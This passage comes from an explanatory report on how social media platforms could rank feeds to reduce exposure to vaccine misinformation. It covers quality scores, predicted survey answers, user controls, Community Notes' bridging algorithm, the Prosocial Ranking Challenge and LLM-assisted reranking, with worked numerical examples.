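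Facebook could also have told readers, next to the headline, that nobody yet knew why the doctor had died. That would have kept the news while removing much of the implication that the vaccine killed him. But it might not have restored many people's willingness to get vaccinated, because the fact-checks that Porter and colleagues tested corrected beliefs without detectably raising intentions to vaccinate.

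## Ranking by quality scores, surveys and user choices

A platform that wants to show people less alarming vaccine content can keep ranking by engagement and add other terms to its value function. Facebook's 2018 switch to meaningful social interactions only changed which reactions counted most. Platforms have also used signals that do not count reactions at all, mainly quality scores, predicted survey answers and the choices users make about their own feeds. With these added, the weighted sum becomes:

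score = engagement terms + a × quality score + b × P(good survey answer) − c × P(user presses "not interested")

Here a, b and c are the weights of the new terms.

In the invented example of the clinic notice and the story of a death after vaccination, the notice scored 0.19 under Facebook's 2018 points and the story scored 0.78. A new term would put the notice first only if it added over 0.59 points more to the notice than to the story. A platform might rate sources from 0 to 1 for trustworthiness and set a, the term's weight, to 1. If the clinic is rated 0.9 and the story comes from an anonymous page rated 0.2, the notice ranks first by 1.09 to 0.98. If the story comes from a newspaper also rated 0.9, it keeps its 0.59-point lead. A survey term might widen that lead, since many readers would call the story worth their time.

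### Rating the quality of a post

A platform can score billions of posts by paying people to rate a sample and training software to imitate them. It can also use a fixed rule, such as Facebook's "click gap" score, which draws on how much organic traffic a website receives, according to Cunningham and colleagues. LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares "knowledge and advice".

YouTube's scores come closest to a public health measure. In *On YouTube's recommendation system*, YouTube describes how trained evaluators rate a video's accuracy and the speaker's expertise and reputation, with medical doctors advising on health topics. Software then extends these ratings to every video. YouTube promotes videos it rates "authoritative" on news and information topics, and it demotes "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. After this demotion began in 2019, Americans spent 70% less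 time watching borderline videos that YouTube had recommended from channels they did not subscribe to. That figure excludes viewers who reached borderline videos in other ways, which is how most borderline viewing now starts.

Ranking by quality requires someone to decide what counts as quality, which makes companies nervous. Gizmodo reports, citing an internal post, that in 2019 Facebook dropped an update meant to favour "high quality" news because it feared accusations of bias against conservatives. It feared this even though it had polled users about which news sources they trusted instead of judging the sources itself.

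Cunningham (2023), a former data scientist at Facebook and Twitter, describes the same nervousness in *Ranking by Engagement*. In 2020 Facebook told News Feed engineers to avoid words such as "trust", "quality" and "authority" and to talk about user preferences instead. He writes that platforms often demote posts that show an indirect sign of bad content, such as a certain pattern of sharing, because demoting the bad content directly would look like taking sides. It would be more efficient to use the pattern to train software that finds the bad content.

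### Why short tests favour engagement

Quality terms usually reduce activity on a platform at first, which is a problem when staff decide whether to release a change after a week or two. Two long tests show how much the result can depend on when it is measured.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the holdout's after three months |
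| Facebook removed some quality terms for a random group | Impressions up about 0.4% after one month | Activity lower after two years |

A launch test would have counted against YouTube's demotion and in favour of dropping Facebook's quality terms. Longer-term evidence suggests that following the test would have been a mistake in both cases, even for a company that cared only about usage. YouTube puts its eventual gain at 0.5% over two and a half months. The Facebook result comes from a book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz, and the size of the two-year loss is not public. The terms that made the most difference at Facebook were those against clickbait and "ad farms", websites that exist mainly to show advertisements.

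A plausible explanation is that clickbait increases clicks immediately, while the people it disappoints leave slowly. Suppose removing the clickbait terms immediately makes each remaining user 0.4% more active but drives away an extra 0.05% of users every month. After two weeks, total activity is up by nearly 0.4%. The gain disappears after eight months, and after two years activity is down by 0.8%. A two-week test would almost certainly miss the departures. If 70% of users normally open the app on a given day, a simple comparison would need more than 100 million people in each group to reliably detect a loss this small.

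Cunningham offers a model of why clicks alone cannot filter out false headlines. Honest publishers pick their most intriguing true headlines, while dishonest ones pick from everything they can invent. Readers learn to distrust intriguing headlines but cannot tell which are false. Let s be how rewarding a headline would be to click if it were true, and κ the level below which every headline is true. Above that level:

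share of headlines that are false = 1 − κ ÷ s

A headline has a 50% chance of being false if its s is twice κ, and a 75% chance if its s is four times κ. The expected reward from clicking is κ in both cases, so readers click on the two headlines equally often, and the platform cannot use click rates to judge which is more likely to be true. Using a quality score to remove false headlines would leave readers better off and give them more reason to return.

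This knowledge is hard to act on. In his interview with Hendrix, Ravi Iyer said it is hard to persuade people that something bad for their current numbers will be good in two years, and that nobody knows in advance which changes will turn out that way. A platform may run thousands of short tests a year, but most platforms have no holdout that lasts longer than a business quarter, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*. Small platforms find it hard to keep many users off new features for long. Moehring and colleagues want platforms to continuously run holdouts of at least 12 months and to publish audited results.

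Longer tests would help public health only where bad content drives people away. Clickbait disappoints a reader within seconds, but someone who reads a false claim about vaccines may never find out it was false. Cunningham reports that demoting what he calls sensitive content, such as abuse or extreme partisanship, often lowers retention. He treats misinformation as a special case. Being false should make it less appealing, but it often concerns sensitive subjects, including vaccines, and supports what the viewer already believes. A two-year test could therefore show that demoting vaccine-sceptical posts drives users away. A company with a health goal would have to measure what people saw, or whether they got vaccinated, as well as how often they came back.

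Asking users about their lives is a weak substitute because ranking changes typically move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Answers to questions about specific recent experiences change more easily. Meta, for example, has asked users whether they saw misinformation or bullying in the past week, but people cannot report misinformation that they believed.

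### From clicks to satisfaction on YouTube

YouTube switched from clicks to watch time in 2012 in response to misleading thumbnails. A tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights might click on a promising thumbnail and find somebody in a bedroom talking about the match. YouTube changed its suggested videos in March and later extended the change to search. In *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube explained that it was counting how much a video added to the whole viewing session, so creators would gain nothing by just making videos longer or shorter.

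Views fell by 20% at once, but total watch time rose. YouTube took this as a sign that viewers were happier, and noted that it also meant more revenue for creators. But a rise in watch time does not show that viewers were happier. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, content can double the length of a session while halving its value to the user. Measuring watch time identifies videos with misleading thumbnails, because people abandon them, but not padded or compulsive videos, because people finish them.

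YouTube later accepted that "not all watchtime is equal". Cristos Goodrow, who helped build the recommender, gave the example of staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that YouTube had changed the system in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", using viewer surveys among other measures. YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". It trains a model on these answers to predict how other viewers would answer, and holds some answers back to check the predictions.

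A simplified version of the calculation is:

expected valued minutes = expected minutes watched × P(four or five stars)

Suppose a viewer would watch 20 minutes of a rant about vaccines, with a 30% chance of rating it highly, or 10 minutes of a nurse explaining side effects, with an 80% chance. Multiplying watch time by the chance of a high rating gives 6 valued minutes for the rant and 8 for the nurse's video, so the nurse's video ranks first despite half the watch time. The real system has no fixed formula. A YouTube director, Beaupré, told PPC Land that the importance of each signal varies between people, and even for the same person over time. Time spent may matter more on a television, while a like or dislike may matter more on a phone.

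If this viewer had a 50% chance of rating the rant highly, it would be worth 10 valued minutes and rank first. YouTube, which has worked on measuring satisfaction for years, says that viewers may be very satisfied by videos claiming the Earth is flat, and that its quality ratings can overrule satisfaction for this reason.

### Predicting everyone's answers from a few

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe were already using surveys about individual posts, a method similar to YouTube's. Platforms choose respondents at random, so a few very active users cannot dominate the results as they can with clicks.

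One platform found a correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which is weak but still useful for choosing among thousands of posts. The 1% of posts with the best predictions would average 0.53 standard deviations above the mean in actual answers, by the earlier calculation.

The gain in health value would be much smaller. Suppose users' answers have a correlation of 0.3 with a post's value to public health, and the predictions are related to health value only through those answers. The predictions then have a correlation of 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 with health value, and the top 1% of posts average only 0.16 standard deviations above the mean in health value. If people tend to value posts that are slightly bad for public health, the top 1% average below the mean.

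The most encouraging result comes from a 15-day test in 2020, in which Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether users would say they were "worth your time". This cut views of misinformation by 12% without anyone having to rate the posts for accuracy. Facebook's later trust-based test on vaccine posts produced about the same reduction. But the 2020 test covered politics, where Facebook already knew that engagement was a poor guide, and it was far too short to show the effect on retention.

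Cunningham's experience was less encouraging. He writes that people often rate misinformation as "informative" and "worth my time", and that answers to most such questions closely follow engagement. This is compatible with the 12% fall because a survey term can demote false posts that most viewers consider a waste of time without demoting those that a committed audience values, which are the harder problem for vaccines.

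Meta now uses predicted survey answers to rank Reels, Facebook's short videos. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that the company asks viewers, in randomly chosen sessions, how well a video matches their interests. When Meta's older rules for guessing interests identified a match, they were right 48.3% of the time. The model that predicts survey answers raised this to 63.2%. The final ranking formula gives a modest boost to videos with high predicted interest and lowers those with low predicted interest.

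In tests with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, so a platform can ask people what interests them without losing activity. Violations of Facebook's content rules fell by only 0.34%. Rule violations are a rough measure of harm, and much vaccine-sceptical content breaks no rule. Still, the results show that a feed can match people's interests better with little change in the amount of bad content it shows.

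### The question decides what the feed improves

Small changes in survey wording can produce different rankings. Workshop participants had often found that asking whether a post makes you angry gets very different answers from asking whether it would make people angry. Asking whether something was "worth your time" sets a low bar, and many people give almost anything a four or five out of five. YouTube once dealt with this by offering mostly positive answers, from "good" to "absolutely outstanding", so that viewers had to choose between degrees of praise.

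In *Retentive Relevance* (2025), Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta compared three survey questions about recommended videos on a large social media platform. They collected about 60,000 to 76,000 answers to each question in 18 countries, then tested whether adding an answer helped a model predict if the user would come back the next day.

| Survey answer added to the model | Correct predictions |
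|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| Whether the video was worth the user's time | 78.0% |
| How well it matched the user's interests | 78.2% |
| How likely the user was to return for more posts like it | 83.0% |

Only the last question made a statistically significant difference, and the researchers built it into the ranking. A post gets a fixed boost if the predicted probability of a positive answer is above 0.76. It gets a demotion if the probability is below 0.38, and the demotion grows as the probability falls. Posts between the two thresholds are not adjusted. Over 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, reported content fell by about 1.4%, and "not interested" responses fell by 2.6%.

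These are improvements for users, but the question mainly helps the company find out what will bring people back, which is what Bakhshi and colleagues designed it to do. Someone who follows anti-vaccine pages every day could truthfully answer "very likely" about each new post, and the feed would then show them more such posts.

Facebook's question about whether a post was "good for the world" comes closer to a public health goal, because it asks people to think beyond themselves. Facebook wanted it for models that would demote unpleasant content. Former employees have said the company chose the wording because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. Several platforms at the workshop had searched for wordings in the same way. A company with a health goal could look for a question whose answers track expert ratings of vaccine posts.

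A survey that asks whether a video is good for the world would still rely on the viewer's judgment, and a person who believes that vaccines are dangerous will say that a false warning about them is good for the world. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, a 2026 paper on using questionnaires more directly in ranking, sets the goal as maximising each user's "true satisfaction". Even if a platform achieved this perfectly, the objective would not account for the people whom an unvaccinated user might infect.

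### Controls that few people touch

Letting users set their own preferences removes some of the guesswork about what they want, but few users do so. On most platforms in the workshop, no more than a few percent of users used any control other than following an account. One platform increased the use of its controls as much as tenfold by making them more prominent or prompting people to use them.

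A setting affects far more people when it is on by default. Meta found that 0.72% of people hid the number of likes on posts when they had to choose to, whereas 35% left the numbers hidden when that was the default. If 2% of users switched on a setting that removed all vaccine-sceptical posts, and they had previously seen an average number of such posts, total exposure would fall by 2%. If the platform switched the setting on for everyone and 35% left it on, exposure could fall by up to about 35%, though probably by less, since the keenest readers of these posts would be the first to switch it off.

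A control can affect people who never use it, because a platform can train a model on the few who do. Facebook did this with the small "X" button that removes a post from a user's feed. People gave negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones, but adding a predicted dislike to the ranking raised "worth your time" answers by 3.3% and cut viral inflammatory content by 8 to 10%. The platform X also gives such predictions a large weight. Under its August 2026 formula, a 1% chance that a user will press "not interested" lowers a post's score by as much as an 86% chance of a like raises it.

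Negative feedback can also correct a misleading like. When Meta introduced "Show More" and "Show Less" buttons on Facebook in 2022, it said that users sometimes like a post and then ask to see less of the same. Cunningham reports that this signal apparently improved both retention and many quality measures. However, people also use controls strategically, for instance by reporting posts they want to hide from others. Opponents of vaccination could press "not interested" on every post from a health agency, and a model trained on that feedback might demote the agency's posts for similar users. Some platforms limit how much these signals count.

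User controls can also have little effect. *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?*, from Tech and Social Cohesion, describes a 2023 study by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, of a Facebook user with health anxiety. The user asked over 100 times to see less of certain content and still saw distressing medical posts.

### Telling a feed what you want

Newer controls let people describe what they want instead of rejecting posts one at a time. Tech and Social Cohesion lists several that platforms were offering, testing or planning in 2025:

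- Meta was testing "Dear Algo" on Threads, where users post requests such as "less celebrity gossip".
- YouTube was experimenting with a custom feed based on a typed prompt.
- TikTok had sliders for seeing more or less of a topic.
- Instagram had announced that users could add and remove topics for Reels.
- X planned to let users adjust their timelines by asking its chatbot, Grok.
- Bluesky let users choose between feeds built by independent developers.

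Facebook also added a "Not Interested" button for Reels in October 2025, according to Tubefilter's *Meta's TikTok-ification continues with a new algorithm for Facebook Reels* (2025). Meta's current description of the ranking, *Facebook Reels AI system*, lists options for customising what people see.

A platform can let users type requests, have software estimate how well each post fits them, and use those estimates in its ranking. Typed requests could be more precise than a button, because someone who presses "not interested" on a vaccine story might be tired of vaccines, that newspaper or bad news in general. In a 2025 study, CTRL-Rec, Carroll and colleagues found that people who typed requests were more satisfied and felt more in control than people who had only menus or sliders. It is less certain that many users will keep typing requests, given how few use a single button.

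An anxious parent could ask for advice from doctors and no frightening stories, and would probably be better off with that feed. Another parent could ask for every reported vaccine injury. Using a quality score to limit what the second parent saw, as YouTube does with satisfaction, might protect other people's children, but it would override the parent's explicit request.

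## Ranking for agreement across divides

A platform that does not want to rate quality itself can use bridging-based ranking, which favours posts that win approval from people who usually disagree. An engagement formula gives every like the same weight, so a post with 1,000 likes from one camp ranks above a post with 400 from each of two opposing camps. A bridging formula would rank the second post higher. This appeals to companies that fear accusations of bias, because their staff do not have to decide which side is right.

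Ranking for agreement across divides takes two forms. One uses records of which people approved of which posts, so it can't rank a post until people have reacted to it. The other uses software to score a post's text for qualities that people in different groups tend to like, such as curiosity or careful reasoning. It can score a post as soon as it appears, but it measures how the post is written, not whether anyone on either side approves of it.

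Saltz, Jalan and Acosta (2024), in *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect*, tested the second form on 460 American news readers. Participants saw ten comments under a political opinion piece and ten under a restaurant guide, either in the newspaper's own order or sorted by constructiveness, curiosity or personal stories. Under the political piece, sorting by constructiveness or curiosity made the comments seem less hostile and about half a standard deviation more informative. Sorting by personal stories made no significant difference there, and some readers saw the stories as emotional or biased. Readers of the restaurant guide found personal stories informative, so a quality that helps on one subject may not help on another.

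### How Community Notes chooses a note

Community Notes, the best-known example of the first form, adds short explanations to posts on X. Twitter began testing it in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers write notes on posts they think are misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. A note appears under the post for everyone only if it scores high enough, so the method ranks notes rather than posts.

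Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the original scoring method, which they developed at Twitter. It treats each rating as a number from 0 (unhelpful) to 1 (helpful) and predicts it as:

rating = baseline + rater's leniency + note's general helpfulness + (rater's leaning × note's leaning)

The model infers raters' left-wing or right-wing leanings from their past ratings, without being given political labels. It assigns similar numbers to people who tend to rate the same notes the same way. If a rater and a note lean the same way, the product of their numbers is positive and the model predicts a better rating. Only the note's general helpfulness score counts towards publication. A note appears if that score is at least 0.40 and counts as unhelpful if it is −0.08 or below. Notes in between are marked "needs more ratings".

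Suppose 100 volunteers rate two notes under a story about a death after vaccination. Ninety have a leaning of +1 and ten of −1. The baseline is 0.3 and everyone is equally lenient.

| | Note that mocks the story | Note that explains it plainly |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from the 90 | 90% | 80% |
| Helpful ratings from the 10 | 10% | 70% |
| Helpful ratings overall | 82% | 79% |
| Note's leaning | 0.40 | 0.05 |
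| Note's general helpfulness | 0.20 | 0.45 |

The mocking note would win a simple vote. But in the model, the note's leaning accounts for most of its support, since 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.4 gives the 90% and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.4 gives the 10%. Only the plain note passes the 0.40 threshold.

The real calculation is stricter. It penalises large helpfulness values five times as heavily as large leanings, so a note scores high on general helpfulness only when leanings cannot explain its ratings. It also drops raters whose early ratings too often differed from the eventual verdict, then runs again. In the original data, this removed about half of all ratings.

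Twitter's surveys suggest that the method chose better notes than a vote did. In December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by this kind of model were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. People who saw notes that had won at least 84% of the vote were 22% less likely to agree. In a larger survey in April 2022, the reduction for notes chosen by the model was 26%, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. Bridging had narrowed the partisan gap in how helpful people found the notes, but nearly 80% of Democrats still found them helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans.

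### Accurate notes that arrive late

The notes on COVID-19 vaccines have been very accurate. Researchers led by John Ayers of the University of California San Diego found 657 such notes among 45,783 from the year to December 2023. With help from an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist, they checked a random sample of 205. *Study Finds X’s (Formerly Twitter’s) Community Notes Provide Accurate, Credible Answers*, from UC San Diego's Qualcomm Institute, reports that 97.5% were entirely accurate and 0.5%, which would be one note, were wrong. About half dealt with alleged side effects. CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say* reports that the posts with view data averaged about a million views each.

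The study did not measure whether the notes changed anyone's beliefs, and one of its authors acknowledged that they reached only a fraction of vaccine misinformation. Other research suggests that this fraction may be small. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) examined about 30,000 notes on health posts and found that the first note took a median of 10.4 hours to appear. The ratings then took another 7.2 hours to produce a verdict, and 87.9% of notes never got one. In *Better with Experience* (2026), only 10.1% of health notes received a "helpful" rating.

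These problems also occur outside health. Across all subjects, posts that get a helpful note get the first one after a median of 15.3 hours, according to *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025). *Needs More Ratings* (2026) reports from earlier studies that a post has typically had about 80% of its engagement by the time notes become visible. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of the programme's first four years, cites a finding that 91% of posts with a proposed note never display one.

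The last two figures give a rough upper limit on how much engagement notes can prevent. If a visible note stopped all further engagement with a post, and posts with visible notes were no more popular than the others, notes would prevent 0.09 × 0.2, or about 1.8%, of engagement with the posts that somebody had tried to correct. The true figure could be higher if volunteers concentrate on the most popular posts, but real notes stop far less than all later engagement, which lowers it.

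Since July 2025, X has allowed AI systems to write notes. This can shorten the wait for a note to be written but does little to shorten the wait for ratings, which still come from people. Ratings take so long partly because of the requirement for agreement, which also gives opponents a way to block a note. The four-year review describes research in which a small fraction of low-quality raters could keep helpful notes from appearing. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) finds that the share of notes rated helpful has broadly declined since May 2024, and warns that writers may give up if most of their notes go unseen.

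A health agency also cannot use the system to get an accurate post confirmed. X lets volunteers write notes saying that a post is not misleading, but such notes cannot reach "helpful" status, according to *Fact-check?* (2026). When X first looked into this, it found that raters often marked these notes unhelpful because the post didn't need one. That makes sense for most posts, but a vaccination notice with hundreds of hostile comments underneath might need a note.

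### Meta's version

Meta introduced Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads when it ended its American fact-checking programme in 2025. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Facebook Community Notes*, Meta's system also looks for agreement among contributors who normally disagree, identifying them only by their rating histories.

In September 2026 Meta began testing Community Notes in sixteen Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. It announced that the US programme had more than 1.4 million contributors and had produced over 50,000 notes, and that more than 200 million people in the United States had seen a note in July. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, calculates that this is one published note for every 28 contributors. He accepts that most members of any volunteer project do little, but argues that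 the figures do not measure effectiveness.

Coverage is a more informative measure. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) found notes on just 3% of the false Instagram posts that one fact-checking website had debunked. The sample reflects only that website's choice of posts. The low share is consistent with Meta's 200 million, since a few notes on very popular posts can reach a huge audience while most false posts have none. In *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* (2026), Mantzarlis later reviewed notes from the November 2026 midterm elections and concluded that amateurs behave differently from professional fact-checkers.

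### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Community Notes shows that bridging can select good explanations, but not what happens when bridging reorders a whole feed. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested this on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025, around the American presidential election. They chose three of the five alternative rankings through a competition among researchers and added the other two themselves.

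The 9,386 participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feeds and sent the posts to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add items before anything appeared on the screen. A control group of 2,729 people kept the platforms' own rankings. Each of the others got one alternative on all three platforms:

- *Uprank bridging* moved up posts and comments that software scored highly for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
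- *Uprank bridging, downrank toxic* also moved down insults, attacks on people's identity and moral outrage.
- *Diverse approval* replaced posts about political or social issues with ones that a language model thought both an average Republican and an average Democrat would find valuable, interesting and engaging.
- *Challenging stereotypes* replaced the most political posts with surprising ones, such as a conservative taking a liberal position.
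- *Add news* inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets with a range of political leanings.

The main outcome was affective polarisation, meaning how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. The table shows the change, in standard deviations, in affective polarisation and in an index of experiences on the platforms. The index covers, for example, whether people had recently learned something useful or seen something bad for the world. An asterisk marks results statistically significant at the 5% level.

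| Ranking | Affective polarisation | Reported experiences |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 |
| Uprank bridging, downrank toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Diverse approval | −0.011 | −0.010 |
| Challenging stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* |
| Add news | −0.044* | −0.068* |
| All five together | −0.027* | −0.038* |

Taken together, the new feeds made people slightly less polarised and their experiences slightly worse. The evidence is stronger for the change in experiences, which is more than three times its standard error, than for the change in polarisation, which is a little over twice its standard error. On a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), the gap between people's feelings about the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 points from an average of 40, but that result on its own is not statistically significant at the 5% level.

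General trust in other people rose a little. The researchers found no effect on well-being, empathy for the other party, support for political violence or news knowledge. The lack of effect on news knowledge is surprising for the group whose feeds contained up to 15% news from reliable outlets, and discouraging for a health campaign that hopes to inform people by adding good sources to their feeds.

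Effects on active time differed by platform, with a fall of 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit but a rise of 0.32 on X. Participants spent only about 5.5 minutes a day on Facebook, 1.8 on Reddit and 3 on X on their computers, so the changes were roughly −7%, −11% and +11%. Time on X could not have risen if the platform's own ranking had already been the best possible one for holding attention. At least on X, then, a less divisive feed need not reduce usage.

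*Diverse approval* is the closest of the five to bridging in the strict sense, and it had no detectable effect on polarisation. It was also the only one that reduced time on X. The polarisation result is only weak evidence against bridging, because the five effects are too imprecise to rank with confidence. *Diverse approval* also relied on a language model's predictions of what each party would like, which the researchers did not systematically check against real people. But the success of *add news*, which did not select for agreement, suggests that feeds can become less polarising for reasons unrelated to bridging.

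The experiment covered only desktop browsers, though most people use social media mainly on their phones. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 3,739 completed the final survey, although people dropped out at similar rates in every group. Stray and colleagues expect the effect would be larger if a platform changed everyone's feed, because politicians and journalists might then write differently, as parties did after Facebook's 2018 change.

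An earlier experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues found a somewhat larger effect in much less time. It also used a browser extension, but moved polarising posts down the feed instead of promoting better ones. After ten days, polarisation had fallen by the equivalent of 2.1 points on the same 100-point scale. The two results are compatible, because the margin of error on the Challenge's 1.5 points runs from about zero to 3. Both experiments also suggest that moving hostile posts down matters. In the Challenge, promoting constructive posts had a statistically significant effect only when the ranking also demoted toxic ones, though the difference between those two groups could be chance.

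A fall of 1.5 points is equal to two and a half years of the usual rise in American polarisation. According to a review that Stray and colleagues cite, one-off exercises to reduce hostility between parties achieve an average fall of 5.4 points. The reviewers doubted whether those gains last or could reach many people, whereas a ranking can run indefinitely for everybody.

### Ranking by written instruction

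The software behind the two *uprank bridging* feeds had to learn from people's ratings of nearly 12,000 online comments. A large language model can do similar work from a written description of what to look for, so a platform can now change what its feed ranks highly by editing that description.

Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, tried this on YouTube recommendations. They used real viewing histories from 97 Americans and gave three language models summaries of the last ten videos a person had watched, along with the 30 videos YouTube recommended next. One instruction was to sort the 30 only by how well they suited the viewer. The other was to consider suitability but also broaden the range of topics and political views, and demote conspiratorial or extreme content.

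With the first instruction, the lists matched viewers' interests better than YouTube's own order but became politically narrower. Two of the three models also moved conspiratorial or extreme videos up for people who had watched such videos before. The third, which tends to refuse openly partisan requests, did not, so the same instruction can produce different feeds on different models. The second instruction substantially reduced exposure to these videos on all three models. Its lists matched viewers' interests less well than the purely personalised ones, but still better than YouTube's.

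These tests used recorded data, and nobody watched the reordered lists. The measurements also depend on a language model's judgement of which videos are conspiratorial or extreme. When the researchers checked those judgements against human ones, the model had found 88% of the videos that people considered problematic, but 38% of the videos it flagged were acceptable to people. The human annotators often disagreed with each other, and a third person had to decide. A feed told to "demote misleading vaccine content" would probably have the same difficulty.

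A platform can also decide what proportion of a feed each kind of content should have. Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift*, do this without a language model and without retraining the recommender. They take the predicted probability that a user will choose an item and multiply it by:

target share of the item's category ÷ current share of the item's category

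Suppose official health information has 5% of a recommender's total probability and the platform wants it to have 10%. The platform multiplies the probability of each health item by 2 and of everything else by about 0.95. If a user has a 2% chance of choosing a clinic's notice and a 3% chance of choosing an alarming news story, the adjusted scores are 4 and 2.8, so the notice moves to the top. If another user has only a 1% chance of choosing the notice, the scores are 2 and 2.8, and the story stays at the top. The overall share of health information rises, but rankings still reflect differences between users.

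On data from a Danish newspaper, steering recommendations towards its editors' chosen mix of categories slightly improved predictions of what readers would click. Giving every category an equal share made the predictions worse. The method brought the overall mix closer to the editors' target, but for the average reader's top ten articles it reduced the mismatch by only about 10%, while an older method reduced it by 87%. Neither method accounts for differences between articles in the same category, and a newspaper's story about a doctor who died after vaccination and its guide to booking an appointment might both count as "news".

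### What bridging would do to vaccine posts

Bridging seems best suited to the comments under health posts, where Facebook's vaccine campaign had the most trouble. A few hundred anti-vaccine users could push a hostile comment to prominence by reacting to it together. The Community Notes model would treat their approval mostly as a sign that the comment leaned their way, so their reactions would add little to its score for general helpfulness. Facebook has already used approval from diverse groups as a signal for ranking comments, according to a leaked document that Stray and colleagues mention.

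The same arithmetic can hide accurate information. With the baseline of 0.3 used earlier, a note needs an average of 70% approval across the two sides. If 95% of vaccine supporters find a correction helpful, at least 45% of sceptics must agree. A correction that only 30% of sceptics accept scores 0.325 and stays hidden, however good its evidence. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) describes a real case of such resistance, in which raters marked a note as having missing or unreliable sources even though it linked to a FactCheck.org article. The note stated that mRNA vaccines do not cause cancer.

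Agreement can also favour falsehoods. Wojcik and colleagues recognise that a poorly sourced note may appeal to people because it fits their assumptions. Their original model measured leaning on a single scale, estimated from ratings on every subject, so the scale mostly reflected the main political divide. If some left-wing followers of alternative medicine and some right-wing opponents of mandates both approved of a false claim about vaccines, the model would count this as agreement between people who usually disagree and raise the claim's score.

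The Chicago Tribune's story about the doctor might also rank well, because alarming vaccine news may affect people in both parties. Allen, Watts and Rand found no significant difference between the parties in how false vaccine posts affected vaccination intentions. Software that rewards compassion and personal stories could likewise promote a gentle, sincere post that wrongly blames the vaccine for a relative's death, and would demote the same claim only if it were written rudely.

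None of these feed experiments included questions about vaccines, so the feed changes could have raised vaccination, lowered it or had no effect. Even a very small effect would matter. If about half of users intend to get vaccinated, a change of 0.027 standard deviations, the size of the Challenge's effect on polarisation, is about 1.35 percentage points, or roughly 3 million of Facebook's 233 million American users in 2021. Detecting a change that small with a single survey after the experiment would take more than 20,000 people in each group. That is far beyond most academic budgets but a tiny fraction of a large platform's users.

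## Who may decide that a feed should serve public health

A platform that builds health into its ranking needs a good reason, because its users did not ask for it and some of them would object. Americans have argued about this in Congress and the courts since 2021. The case for a health objective has four premises:

- Every ranking favours some posts over others, so no feed is neutral.
- Some posts lead to harm for people who never saw them, such as a baby too young for the measles vaccine.
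- The platform can foresee this harm.
- Anyone who can foresee that a choice will harm others should take the harm into account.

If all four hold, a platform should give public health some weight in its ranking. This is a case for social alignment, so it applies even to a company that has never announced a health goal. It leaves open how much weight is right and who should set it.

### Neutral rules and neutral effects

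No ranking has neutral effects. Moehring and colleagues point out that even a chronological feed rewards spam-like posting. A health agency that posts twice a week will appear there less often than a campaigner who posts forty times a day.

A ranking rule can be neutral even when its effects are not. A chronological feed treats posts that praise vaccines the same way as posts that condemn them, and so does a formula that counts likes. A health objective would treat them differently because of their content.

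American courts have started to make a similar distinction. In late 2024 a federal judge allowed California to restrict algorithmic feeds for minors. The judge separated parts of an algorithm that convey a point of view, such as content moderation, from functional parts, such as optimisation for time spent. If other courts agree, a law against maximising time spent is more likely to be upheld than a law requiring feeds to favour vaccination.

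No feed is neutral, so a platform cannot simply stop influencing people. It does not follow that taking a side on vaccines is as acceptable as putting the newest post first.

### Harm that depends on other people's choices

A vaccine-sceptical post harms a third party only if it persuades a reader, who then skips the vaccine, catches the disease and passes it on. Defenders of free speech can argue that adults are entitled to hear bad arguments, and that responsibility lies with the person who decides. American law protects much false speech on similar grounds. Will Creeley of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression told a Senate hearing in October 2025 that his organisation's one rule is "if it's protected, we'll defend it" (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2025).

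This is a strong objection to a government ban but a weaker one to a change in ranking. Nobody is entitled to a high place in a stranger's feed, and people can still look up a demoted post. Demotion still needs some justification, since few users will scroll down to a post ranked 900th.

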